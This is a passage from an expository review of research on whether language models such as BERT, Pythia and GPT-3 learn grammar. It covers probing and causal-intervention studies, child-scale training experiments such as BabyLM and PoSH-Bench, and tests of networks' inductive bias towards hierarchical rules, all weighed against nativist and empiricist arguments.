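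*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Polar Probe, a newer design that predicts the direction and type of each grammatical link between words. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) keeps the older structural probe but scores each type of link separately, so that high scores on easy links don't obscure failures on hard ones.

### Probe scores and minimal pairs

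If models use the trees that probes find to choose words, models in which probes find more accurate trees should do better on minimal pairs. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on each model and compared the probes' scores with the model's accuracy on BLiMP, the standard set of English minimal pairs.

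None of the three probes predicted overall BLiMP accuracy. The structural probe's score explained about 5% of the differences in accuracy between models, which was not statistically significant. It did not predict accuracy on subject-verb agreement or filler-gap dependencies either, although both should depend on structure. It did predict accuracy on reflexives such as "themselves", but Agarwal and colleagues suspect this was a coincidence, because a control probe they had trained on a task unrelated to syntax also predicted accuracy on one kind of minimal pair.

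They also looked at individual sentences from the hardest tests. For agreement, for example, they checked whether the probe found the link between subject and verb, and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. The two outcomes matched in only 40% to 60% of cases.

This result undermines the assumption that a high probe score explains good behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the models don't represent syntactic trees, because a probe may recover a tree imperfectly and a comparison of 32 models can miss a modest relationship. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that tests of behaviour remain the better guide to what a model can do. But those tests had already left the question open, so the remaining option is to change the internal states.

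### Deleting information

Standard philosophical accounts generally hold that a state represents something only if it both correlates with that thing and plays a causal part in how the system responds (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for this causal role by deleting information from BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the information it used from the vectors, and trained another probe on what remained, repeating this until no probe could beat always choosing the most common label. They then checked how well BERT could still fill in blanks.

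Deleting anything from a vector can make the model's predictions worse, so the researchers compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT chose the correct word about 57% of the time.

| Property deleted from the final layer | Probe's accuracy before deletion | BERT's accuracy after deletion | BERT's accuracy after a random deletion of the same size |
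|---|---|---|---|
| Broad word class (noun, verb) | 84.4% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Detailed word class (singular noun, plural noun) | 78.3% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Type of dependency link (subject, object) | 71.2% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Whether a phrase starts at the word | 85.5% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| Whether a phrase ends at the word | 83.2% | 56.2% | 57.3% |

BERT clearly uses word classes to choose words. Phrase boundaries gave a different result. A probe could read them off the vectors with about 85% accuracy, yet deleting them made almost no difference to BERT's choices. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much BERT depended on the information. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last.

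The test was uninformative for dependency links because the procedure had to delete so much that nothing useful was left, and the random deletion did equal damage. In a version where BERT could see the word it had to name, deleting the links lowered its accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%, and random deletion lowered it to 12.3%. Elazar and colleagues took the first drop as evidence that BERT uses the links, but most of the damage may have come from the amount of information removed.

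### Making a model misread a sentence

Deletion is a crude test because a damaged model can fail for many reasons. Changing one grammatical feature and correctly predicting the resulting error is more convincing. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, did this with sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The verb in the blank should agree with "skater" because the blank is outside the relative clause "the officers love". If BERT treated the blank as part of that clause, it should be more likely to choose "are", to agree with "officers".

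They used linear probes to find the directions in BERT's vectors that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. They then changed the blank's vector to put it on the "inside" side and let BERT finish its computation. The sentences they used to find the directions were all in the past tense, where nearly all English verbs have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the directions were unlikely to contain information about number.

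In the middle layers, this change to the vector raised the probability of the wrong verb, initially about 8%, by up to 14 percentage points. Changing the vector in the opposite direction had little effect overall, because BERT was already nearly always right. But in the sentences BERT had got wrong, it lowered the probability of an error by up to 16 points. The changes had no significant effect where grammar predicts none, such as when both nouns were singular or when the sentence had no relative clause. Changing random directions did not produce the same pattern.

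Probes detected relative clauses in every layer of BERT, but only changes to the middle layers had the predicted effect. This is further evidence that a model does not necessarily use the information a probe can find. Changes along directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected sentences with other types, though less strongly. BERT's representation of relative clauses therefore seems to be partly general and partly specific to each type.

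This experiment is among the best evidence that BERT doesn't just use the simplest shortcut, which is to match the verb to the first noun. A model that always did this would choose "is" to agree with "skater" whether or not the blank was inside a relative clause, but BERT's choice depended at least partly on the clause boundary. The effect was modest, though, and BERT usually still chose the right verb.

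Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, produced a much larger effect by changing whether BERT represented the subject as singular or plural. They found a small set of directions b₁ to b_k that encode number, measured a vector's coordinate λ_j along each, and replaced the vector h with:

h̃ = h − α Σ_j λ_j b_j

If α is 1, this erases the information about number. If α is 2, the vector becomes its mirror image and should encode the opposite number. They tested values of 2 and above, and the effect was strongest with α = 5 and eight directions.

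BERT normally chose correctly between "is" and "are" 91.7% of the time. When Hao and Linzen changed the vectors of all the words at layer 8 along directions that encode number, it chose the wrong verb 84.6% of the time. These changes did not impair BERT's predictions of words that have no number, such as prepositions, but changes along eight random directions raised a standard measure of prediction error on those words about fifty-fold. Hao and Linzen got similar results from 25 versions of BERT that had started training from different random values.

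Researchers have also traced where BERT encodes the subject's number. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the verb should be singular. In the early layers, changing the vector of "author" alone was enough to switch the predicted verb from singular to plural, while in the last layers the information was at the position of the verb. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", "admires" also shows that the subject is singular, and the information was spread over several positions.

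This is strong evidence that BERT uses a separate, readable code for number, but weaker evidence that it identifies subjects. "Author" is also the first noun in these sentences, so a model that used the first-noun shortcut would respond to the change in the same way.

### One mechanism for many constructions

Questions, relative clauses and several other constructions contain filler-gap dependencies. Behavioural tests left it unclear whether networks learn one general pattern or a separate one for each construction. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) investigated this in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions* by transplanting part of a network's internal state from one sentence into another.

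They used pairs such as "I know that the man liked", where the next word should be something like "him", and "I know who the man liked", where the sentence can end because "who" is the object. They searched for a single direction a in the model's vectors that carried this difference. If b is the vector from the "that" sentence and s is the vector from the "who" sentence, the transplant is:

b + (s·a − b·a) a

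The intervention replaces the "that" sentence's value along direction a with the "who" sentence's value and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. If direction a encodes whether a filler still needs a gap, the model should now predict that the sentence ends after "I know that the man liked".

The next step was to test whether a direction learned from some constructions also worked in another. They used seven, including these:

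- *questions*, such as "Who did the man like?"
- *restrictive relative clauses*, such as "The boy who the man liked was …"
- *clefts*, such as "It was the boy that the man liked"
- *topicalization*, such as "Actually, the boy the man liked"

The models were three versions of Pythia, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open models that, like GPT-3, predict each word from the words before it.

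The search for a direction is a form of training, so it could have found something unrelated to fillers and gaps. Boguraev and colleagues therefore included two controls. One was subject-verb agreement, which involves distant words but no gap. The other used verbs that take an object, such as "liked", and verbs that do not, such as "ran", so the model had to choose between the same endings as in the filler-gap sentences. Directions learned from some filler-gap constructions transferred to one left out of the search, and the effect was significantly larger than for either control. In single-clause sentences, this was true at every position from the filler to the verb.

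However, the shared mechanism was not as uniform as a textbook rule:

- *Transfer depended on the type of filler.* It was weaker when one construction had a person as the filler ("who") and the other had a thing ("what"), a difference that plays no part in the usual grammatical account.
- *Rare constructions depended on common ones.* Directions learned from common constructions tended to transfer to rarer ones, especially where the two had grammatical features in common. Topicalization, which is rare and unlike the others, benefited little.
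- *Transfer across clauses was weak.* Many theories of grammar treat a filler-gap dependency in the same way wherever it occurs, but directions learned from sentences with one clause carried over only partly to sentences with a clause inside another.

Nativists could see the model's dependence on particular words and frequencies as a sign that it learned a collection of habits. Boguraev and colleagues respond that people's grammar may be just as uneven, since people's judgments vary and most theories allow exceptions. Their experiments do not include the comparable evidence about people needed to settle this. They also tested only English sentences generated from templates.

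Kumon and Yanaka, in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), examined smaller parts of the network. To find out what a component contributed, such as a single attention operation, they copied its output while the model processed one sentence into the model's processing of another. They found a shared mechanism for filler-gap dependencies, concentrated in the early to middle layers, but none for negative polarity items such as "ever". Models may therefore have something close to a general rule for filler-gap dependencies and a set of separate solutions for negative polarity items, even if they do well on minimal pairs for both.

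### What follows for GPT-3

Any claim about GPT-3's internal grammar is an inference from other models. The best evidence comes from work on Pythia, which has the same general design and training goal as GPT-3. Boguraev and colleagues found similar results in all three sizes of Pythia, although GPT-3 is 25 times the size of the largest. GPT-3 also responded to fillers and gaps in behavioural tests, so it is reasonable to expect that it has a mechanism shared by several filler-gap constructions.

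It is less certain that the findings about BERT apply to GPT-3, because BERT, unlike GPT-3, can also use the words after a blank. GPT-3 must somehow keep track of whether a subject is singular or plural to make distant verbs agree with it, but it may not do so in the way that Hao and Linzen found in BERT.

There is little basis for claiming that GPT-3 contains whole sentence trees. GPT-2, its direct predecessor, did no better than a trivial baseline when Hall Maudslay and Cotterell applied the structural probe to nonsense sentences. GPT-3's good results on minimal pairs do not show that it contains the trees either, because Agarwal and colleagues found that such results are not associated with high probe scores.

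## Is a child's amount of language enough?

GPT-3 learned much of English grammar, but it trained on far more language than any child could hear. If it needed all that text, its success is weak evidence about how children learn. Researchers have tested whether that much is necessary by training networks on about as much language as a child hears. Some studies also removed the sentences that would teach a rule directly.

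### Counting the words

Estimates of how many words a child hears by age five vary widely. Yang and colleagues cite three: 15 to 55 million (Hart and Risley, 1992), 10 to 35 million (Gilkerson and colleagues, 2017) and 6 to 60 million (Frank, 2023).

Published figures for GPT-3 also disagree. Lan and colleagues give 114 billion tokens, and Frank gives 500 billion words. According to Brown and colleagues' *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI collected 499 billion tokens, 410 billion of them from filtered web pages. It then trained the model on 300 billion tokens, drawing more heavily on the sources it considered better. Training covered less than half of the web pages but went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. GPT-3 was therefore trained on about 240 billion different tokens, some of them more than once. Frank's figure matches the size of the whole collection if tokens are counted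 as words, while Lan and colleagues' figure matches nothing in the breakdown.

Tokens are often shorter than words. When Yang and colleagues split 100 million words into tokens, using a vocabulary about the size of GPT-3's, they got roughly 145 million tokens. At that rate, GPT-3 was trained on about 200 billion words, which is more than 3,000 times Frank's highest estimate for a five-year-old and more than 30,000 times his lowest.

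The kind of language also differs. According to *How poor is the stimulus?* (Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues, 2023), sentences average 25 words in Wikipedia and five in CHILDES, the standard archive of transcribed conversations with children. Longer sentences have more room for clauses inside clauses, so a million words of Wikipedia probably contain more evidence about nesting than a million words of talk to a toddler.

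### What a transcript leaves out

Yedetore and colleagues point out that a child gets more than words, including the rhythm and melody of speech, the things in view, the meaning of what people say, and social interaction. All of these may give clues to grammar. A pause, for example, often falls at the edge of a phrase. But text makes some things easier, since it is already divided into words.

Sight cannot be essential, because blind children learn to talk. Training models with pictures or a teacher has not helped much so far. The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition for training models on no more than 100 million words, has run separate contests for each. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the call for papers for the fourth round, reports that no picture-trained entry beat the organisers' own models and no teacher-trained entry beat the best text-only ones. In the entry that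 won the teacher contest in 2025, a larger language model scored the learner's stories for coherence, readability and creativity. That has little in common with a parent answering a two-year-old, so these results are weak evidence about what interaction does for children.

Another defence of large training sets is that training stands in for evolution as well as childhood. A network starts with random parameters, while a child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped over millions of years. On this view, it is unfair to compare GPT-3's 200 billion words with one child's experience alone.

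The argument is reasonable, but it considerably weakens the empiricist's case. If part of the training corresponds to evolution, a trained network already has whatever children are born with, so its success cannot show that children are born without grammar. The analogy is also loose. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, while GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so genes cannot pass on anything like a trained network, and none of them encodes English. At most, evolution could supply general preferences that make a language easier to learn. Researchers can imitate this by training a network briefly on something simpler and then on as much language as a child hears, as Yang and colleagues did in one of the experiments described below.

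### Learning questions from speech to children

Yedetore and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the North American part of CHILDES. They removed the children's speech, which left 9.6 million words, and used 90% of these for training. They trained each type of network ten times from different random starting points.

The networks predicted new sentences better than a 5-gram model and did well on most of Zorro, the set of minimal pairs with simple vocabulary. Yedetore and colleagues then tested them on the main-auxiliary rule for yes/no questions. From each statement, such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try", they made six candidate questions by putting either auxiliary at the front and deleting the first auxiliary, the main auxiliary or neither.

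| | Delete the first auxiliary | Delete the main auxiliary | Delete neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Front the first** | Has the dog who seen a boy did try? | Has the dog who has seen a boy try? | Has the dog who has seen a boy did try? |
| **Front the main one** | Did the dog who seen a boy did try? | **Did the dog who has seen a boy try?** | Did the dog who has seen a boy did try? |

The networks chose the correct question, in bold, second least often. They most often preferred "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?" Like the correct question, it contains no unusual sequence of neighbouring words, so a network has to connect "has" at the start with "try" at the end to reject it. Both types of network preferred a question that depended at least partly on word order more than 70% of the time.

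In a second experiment, Yedetore and colleagues tested the rule more directly by training networks to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 pairs from CHILDES. On ordinary new examples, the networks nearly always chose the right first word. When the main auxiliary was not the first in the sentence, their choices fitted the first-auxiliary rule better than the correct rule. Their choices also depended on the particular words. With some pairs of auxiliaries, a network usually fronted the same one wherever it stood in the sentence. Training first on all the CHILDES text, which might have shown the networks that English is built from phrases, slightly helped the LSTMs and slightly harmed the transformers.

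These results refute the idea that any learner that captures the statistics of speech to children will find the question rule. Yedetore and colleagues also think it more likely that a learner needs a bias towards nested structure to find the rule, since LSTMs and transformers are the best general learners available. The evidence for this is weaker, because their training text is slightly smaller than the 10 to 33 million words they estimate American children hear by the age of three, and the younger children in Crain and Nakayama's study got most of these questions wrong too. The networks' errors are a better reason than their low scores to doubt that a general learner can find the rule, since children very rarely front the wrong auxiliary.

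### The BabyLM challenge

A child hears an estimated 24 to 84 million words by the age of 12, which the BabyLM organisers rounded up to set their limit of 100 million. A smaller contest allows 10 million words, about what a child hears in the first two to five years.

In the first round, in 2023, participants had to use a text collection that the organisers supplied. About 56% of it was transcribed or scripted speech, mostly film subtitles, and only 5% was speech to children, because fewer than 10 million words of such transcripts exist (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*). The 31 teams submitted 162 models. Both text contests were won by ELC-BERT, a variant of the fill-in-the-blank model BERT in which each layer can draw directly on all the earlier ones.

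GPT-BERT won the second round in 2024, according to *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025). The model combines filling in blanks with predicting the next word. The table shows the winners' scores on BLiMP, the standard set of English minimal pairs. The GPT-BERT scores come from a review of this research, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026).

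| Model | Training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' best model, 2023 | 10 million words | 63% |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million words | 81% |
| Organisers' best model, 2023 | 100 million words | 75% |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 86% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | about 2 trillion tokens | 84% |
| People | | 88.6% |

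A network with a child's amount of text can therefore match one that has read about ten thousand times as much. This is the best evidence for the empiricist side at this scale, because it shows that GPT-3's enormous training set was not necessary for most of what BLiMP tests. But the comparison with children is less close than the word counts suggest, for several reasons:

- *Both winners could use the words after a blank.* A listener cannot. The best model in the review that only predicts the next word, a GPT-2 trained on 100 million words, scored 75%.
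- *The networks read the same text many times.* The early rounds set no limit on this. The organisers argued that people also revisit what they have heard, in memory, but nobody hears their whole childhood ten times.
- *GPT-BERT's text was not much like a child's.* Its makers mixed the BabyLM collection with educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a set of texts that a much larger language model had written. Only about 10% of the result was speech to children.
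- *The test was slightly easier.* The organisers dropped any pair with a word that was rare or missing in the 10-million-word collection, while the human score is for all the pairs.

In the third round, in 2025, the organisers limited models to about ten readings of the permitted text. They also added tests of how closely models resemble people, such as whether words that surprise the model take people longer to read. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports 32 models from 15 teams. Among models trained on 100 million words, the winner on language tasks scored 58.4 on an average that includes BLiMP, below the 63.0 of the best version of GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained under the new limit. With 10 million words, the winner scored 58.3 against GPT-BERT's 57.3. Progress has slowed, although the limit on repetition also made the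 task harder.

The fourth round, in 2026, kept BLiMP among its tests, as *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes, and added a contest for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. The contest's text comes from Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues' *BabyBabelLM* (2025), which gathers child-appropriate text in 45 languages. The best-supplied languages have 100 million words each, others 10 million and the rest 1 million. A collection like this could help show whether one general learner can acquire the different rules of different languages, which English alone cannot settle. The material is uneven, though, and the Dutch part contains very little speech.

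Bazin and colleagues conclude that results from the models neither refute the argument from the poverty of the stimulus nor show that universal grammar is necessary. That is fair, because BLiMP mostly covers grammar that ordinary text illustrates well, while the argument concerns rules for which evidence is scarce. They also infer that networks and children learn in different ways, because the share of speech in the training text makes no consistent difference to the networks' scores. This is less convincing, since they cite work showing that Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little speech addressed to them. Those children still learn their language, so a network that learns about equally well from different kinds of language may resemble a child in that respect.

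### Withholding the evidence

Even a small training set contains some examples of rare constructions. Researchers can test whether a network can learn a construction from indirect evidence alone by removing those examples and training the network on the rest, a method called ablation.

In *Language models learn rare phenomena from less rare phenomena* (2024), Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald did this with phrases like "a beautiful five days", the construction on which Mahowald had tested GPT-3. The same year, Abhinav Patil and colleagues applied the method, which they called filtered corpus training, to a wider range of constructions. They found that networks could generalise from indirect evidence to several of the constructions in BLiMP, including islands and reflexives such as "herself".

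Both results count against the idea that a learner must encounter a construction to learn it, but neither fully addresses the nativist argument. Nativists have not based their case on phrases like "a beautiful five days", and Patil and colleagues used text written for adults, as Yang and colleagues point out. In their own study, PoSH-Bench, Yang and colleagues tested the constructions that nativists cite, using child-scale text with the relevant evidence removed.

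### PoSH-Bench

PoSH-Bench (the name abbreviates "Poverty of the Stimulus Hypothesis") covers four areas of grammar, with 4,500 minimal pairs in nine groups.

| Area | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Sentences with direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? | 0.22% |
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | none to remove |
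| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. | 0.067% |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? | none to remove |

Binding here means a word like "herself" must refer to someone in its own clause. The rule about "wanna" is subtler. English speakers can shorten "Who do you want to kiss?" to "Who do you wanna kiss?", but cannot shorten "Who do you want to laugh?", where "who" is the person who would laugh. Linguists explain this by the gap that "who" leaves between "want" and "to" in the second question.

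Yang and colleagues built training sets of 10, 30 and 50 million words, the range in which they place a child's experience between the ages of three and five. About three-quarters of each was transcribed speech, and the rest consisted of children's stories, older books and Wikipedia articles in simple English. They prepared three versions:

1. *Filtered.* A program removed every question with a relative clause attached to its subject, and every sentence in which at least two nouns or pronouns came before a reflexive. The program was deliberately too strict. When the researchers checked 1,000 remaining sentences of each kind by hand, they found no deciding questions and six deciding sentences for binding.
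2. *Restored.* They put such sentences back at their natural rate.
3. *Wikipedia.* They used the same number of words of ordinary encyclopedia text.

They also made an unfiltered set of 100 million words. They trained a GPT-2-type transformer, an LSTM and a 5-gram model on each set, training each network three times. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model passed, with the original GPT-2, which learned from 40 gigabytes of web text, for comparison.

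| Area | 5-gram, 10M filtered | Transformer, 10M filtered | 5-gram, 50M filtered | Transformer, 50M filtered | Transformer, 100M unfiltered | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 58.3 | 68.2 | 61.4 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Question formation | 60.7 | 55.7 | 56.9 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 78.7 |
| Binding | 45.3 | 52.8 | 43.1 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| "Wanna" | 77.4 | 77.7 | 74.6 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 43.6 |

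Yang and colleagues emphasise that the transformer performed above chance in all four areas after only 10 million filtered words. They think this challenges the assumption that the input is too poor for a learner without innate grammar.

The 5-gram model's scores undermine much of that claim. It passed 60.7% of the question pairs at 10 million words, which is also well above chance and better than the transformer. Yet it uses only the four preceding words, so when it reaches "leave" it cannot take into account whether the sentence began with "Will" or "Did". It must have relied on short word sequences that are more common in the correct questions, as Reali and Christiansen's word-pair models did. A score above 50% therefore shows only that a model is not choosing at random. With 1,500 question pairs, even 53% is unlikely to be luck, but it is far below what a model that had learned the rule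 would score.

The 5-gram model's score on the same pairs is a better baseline. At 10 million words, the transformer did no better than the 5-gram model on "wanna" and worse on questions. It did better on islands and binding, and its lead on binding grew from about 7 points to 22 as the filtered text increased to 50 million words. Binding is therefore the best evidence in the study that a network can learn a disputed rule without direct examples.

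The transformer may have learned something simpler than the rule for reflexives. After training on 100 million words, it scored 91.1% on pairs like "The boy said the girl likes herself". It scored only 55.1% on pairs with another noun inside the subject, such as "The boy said that John's sister likes herself" or "The girl said that the man who likes the woman trusts himself". Matching the reflexive to the nearest noun gives the right answer in the first of these two examples and the wrong one in the second. A model that relied on the nearest noun would score around 50% on a mixture of the two types, close to the transformer's score.

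The "wanna" pairs have their own weakness. In "Who do you wanna laugh?", "who" can only be the subject of "laugh". A model could reject the sentence just by learning that "laugh" takes no object, without learning anything about when "want to" can contract to "wanna".

### Networks and children on the same rules

Children improve quickly on these constructions. Yang and colleagues collect the following results from earlier studies:

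| Area | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 38% (3 years 2 months to 4 years 7 months) | 80% (4 years 7 months to 5 years 11 months) |
| Binding | 57.5% (4 to 4½ years) | 89.4% (6 to 6½ years) |
| Islands of the "after seeing" type | 67% (3 years) | 78% (4 years) |
| Islands with a relative clause | 55.3% (3 to 4 years) | 92.5% (4 to 5 years) |

The children's 38% and the transformer's 55.7% are not directly comparable, because the children had to produce the question, which nobody can do by guessing, while the network only chose between two sentences. The direction of change is easier to compare. Children roughly doubled their score on questions within a couple of years. The transformer's score fell slightly as its training text grew and was indistinguishable from chance at 100 million words, even though that text included direct evidence. The LSTM ended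 at 45.1%, so it preferred the wrong question more often than the right one. On islands with a relative clause, the transformer scored 37.4% at 10 million filtered words and 65.4% at 100 million, still far below a child of four or five. Chang and colleagues also found that networks at this scale only partly learned islands.

More text does eventually help. GPT-2 passed 78.7% of the question pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored between 91.6% (on "wanna") and 100% (on one of the binding groups) across all nine groups. Yang and colleagues used these scores to check that their pairs have clear answers. They asked GPT-5.4 which of the two sentences was grammatical instead of measuring probabilities, and it was trained on far more language than a child hears, probably including linguistics textbooks. Its success shows that the rules can be learned from some kind and amount of text.

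### What direct evidence and the type of text contributed

Removing direct evidence made little difference to the transformers. On binding, after training on 50 million words, they scored 65.1% without it and 62.1% with it. On questions, they scored 53.8% without it and 54.1% with it. Yang and colleagues pooled the results in a statistical model and found no consistent benefit from direct evidence in either type of network.

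For binding, this supports the empiricist claim that learners can acquire a rule from indirect evidence. For questions it is uninformative, because a network that has not learned a rule cannot get worse at it when the examples are removed. The restored examples were also few, about 3,000 (0.22%) of the 1.4 million sentences in the 10-million-word set. A child who could learn the rule from 3,000 examples, or from none, would have some ability that these networks lack, but the experiment does not identify that ability or show that it is specific to language.

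Yang and colleagues also report that the networks learned more from child-style text than from Wikipedia. Most of that advantage comes from "wanna", which occurs in only about one in 9,000 sentences of their Wikipedia text. On questions, transformers trained on Wikipedia did better, scoring between 58.7% and 61.0% at every size, while those trained on child-style text never exceeded 55.7%. A likely reason is that Wikipedia's longer sentences give a network more practice with clauses inside clauses. If so, some of GPT-3's grammar may come as much from edited prose as from the number of words.

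### Adding a bias

If general networks learn too slowly, a nativist would expect a suitable built-in bias to help. Yang and colleagues tested three such biases in a small transformer trained on 10 million words of filtered text.

Before its training on English, the network practised for 2,000 steps on strings of several kinds of brackets, in which every opening bracket needs a later partner. This gives it a mild bias towards tracking items that belong together but are far apart. It is also a small-scale version of the idea that evolution prepares a learner in advance.

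*Sentence trees.* Training pushes the Tree-Planted Transformer's attention towards words that are close in the sentence's grammatical tree. A separate program, the spaCy parser, supplied the trees. This bias was the strongest of the three and the most specific to language.

*A short memory that grows.* Young children have limited working memory, and the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed in 1990 that this helps them, because it makes them concentrate on small pieces of language. To imitate this, the researchers lowered the attention that each word gives to distant words and relaxed the restriction as training went on:

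attention weights = softmax(q·K + rᵗ × b)

Here q·K is the network's ordinary score for each earlier word, b is minus the distance to that word, r is 0.6, and t counts the passes through the training text. Softmax turns the scores into proportions. When t is 1, a word ten places back loses 6 points, which divides its share, relative to that of a word at no distance, by about 400. When t is 10, it loses only 0.06 points, which has little effect.

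Sentence trees produced the best results on the three general tests (BLiMP, Zorro and SCaMP), and the growing memory came second. On PoSH-Bench, the differences were smaller and less consistent. Sentence trees helped with questions and binding but not islands. Scores on islands improved when the researchers combined the bracket practice with the growing memory. No bias helped in every case, and none brought the models up to children's level.

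This is awkward for both sides. An empiricist cannot say that ordinary networks learn the disputed rules from a child's amount of language. A nativist might have expected a network given the structure of every sentence to master structure-dependent rules, but it did not. The test used only one small network, 10 million words and one way of building in each bias, so a different design could do better. The bias that helped most came from a parser trained on sentences annotated by people, which is far more specific help than most nativists would attribute to a child's genes.

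## Do networks prefer hierarchical rules from the start?

A network that learns a structure-dependent rule from text is evidence against innate grammar only if it didn't start with an equivalent bias. A network's design can introduce such a bias unintentionally, as Dupre suggests attention may. Researchers test for this by training a network on examples that fit both a linear rule and a hierarchical (structure-dependent) one, then testing it on sentences where the rules give different answers. Because the training examples fit both rules, the rule the network follows on these sentences reveals its inductive bias.

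### Copying statements and forming questions

In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) ran this test on the auxiliary rule, using a miniature English with 66 words. Each network received a statement followed by a marker indicating whether to copy the statement or turn it into a question. The training questions came only from statements in which the first auxiliary was also the main one, such as "The newt can confuse my yak who will sleep". Statements with a relative clause in the subject, such as "The newt who will sleep can confuse my yak", appeared only in the copying task, so the networks never saw a question made from one.

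They tested six designs, all of which read one word at a time: a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a gated recurrent unit (GRU, a close relative of the LSTM), each with and without attention. They trained 100 copies of each design, from different random starting points, on each of two versions of the language, for a total of 1,200 networks. One version used "can", "could", "will" and "would", which never change form. The other used "do" and "does", which agree with the subject, giving the network an extra clue to sentence structure.

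Most of the networks had no trouble with new sentences of the types they had trained on. On the withheld questions, McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word, because even the best design produced the whole question correctly just 13% of the time. The results varied in three ways:

- *Design.* Only the GRU with attention strongly preferred the main auxiliary. Without attention, the GRU chose the first auxiliary nearly every time.
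- *Random start.* Copies of the same design often behaved differently. Most LSTMs with attention followed the linear rule, but one followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly.
- *Language.* All six designs chose the main auxiliary more often when the auxiliaries agreed with their subjects.

McCoy and colleagues concluded that a learner can reach the hierarchical rule without an innate constraint that excludes linear rules, but they left open the milder claim that a learner needs some bias towards hierarchy. Even the successful design made a mistake that Crain and Nakayama never heard a child make. In 24% of its answers, it fronted the right auxiliary but deleted the wrong one, as in "Could his newt who giggle could swim?"

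### Networks that follow a sentence's tree

A network might also choose the main auxiliary because of some quirk of the question task. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) therefore added a task with a different rule. The network had to put a past-tense sentence into the present, turning "My zebra by the yaks swam" into "My zebra by the yaks swims". In the training examples, the subject and the noun nearest the verb were both singular or both plural, so a network could match the verb to either one. A network with a general bias towards hierarchy should choose the correct rule in both tasks.

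They also tested networks designed around trees. One type, the ordered-neurons LSTM, can form its own rough tree. Another receives the correct tree for each sentence, follows it to combine the words into phrases, and produces its answer by building a tree. The table shows how often each network followed the hierarchical rule, as the median of 100 copies of each.

| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
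| GRU without attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU with attention based on position | 78% | 0% |
| Simple recurrent network with attention based on content | 64% | 0% |
| LSTM with attention based on position | 5% | 0% |
| Ordered-neurons LSTM | 5% | 5% |
| GRU without attention, with brackets around phrases in the text | 35% | 0% |
| Tree network with correct trees | 99% | 94% |
| Tree network with incorrect trees | 5% | 7% |

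Only the network with correct trees followed the hierarchical rule in both tasks. Marking the phrases with brackets was not enough, and neither was a tree-shaped design with the wrong trees. The GRU and the simple recurrent network had done fairly well on questions, but on the other task they always matched the verb to the nearest noun, so their success on questions did not reflect a general bias towards hierarchy. That success was also unstable, with copies of the simple recurrent network scoring anywhere from 17% to 90%. A small engineering change, limiting the size of the numbers an LSTM could store, raised its score on questions from 5% to 43%.

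Training could override the tree network's bias toward hierarchical rules. When McCoy and colleagues trained it on examples that fitted only the linear first-auxiliary rule, it always fronted the first auxiliary.

McCoy and colleagues took these results to suggest that learners need built-in syntactic structure, at least if they learn from text alone. This supports nativism, but it is a weaker claim than universal grammar. The researchers supplied the trees, which children would have to find on their own. They suggest that children might do so using the melody of speech or the meaning of what they hear. The researchers also caution that people may be more inclined than these networks to extend a pattern from one construction to another.

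### A preference learned from text

Those networks started each task with random parameters, whereas a child who begins to form complex questions already knows a good deal of the language. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested whether a network can acquire a preference for grammatical rules by first training on ordinary text. They trained versions of RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in blanks, on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the standard RoBERTa, which was trained on about 30 billion.

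Each network then learned to sort sentences into two groups that differed in two ways. In one task, all the sentences in the first group had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" before "a". New sentences with only one of these features showed which one the network had relied on. Each of the 20 tasks paired a grammatical feature with a superficial one.

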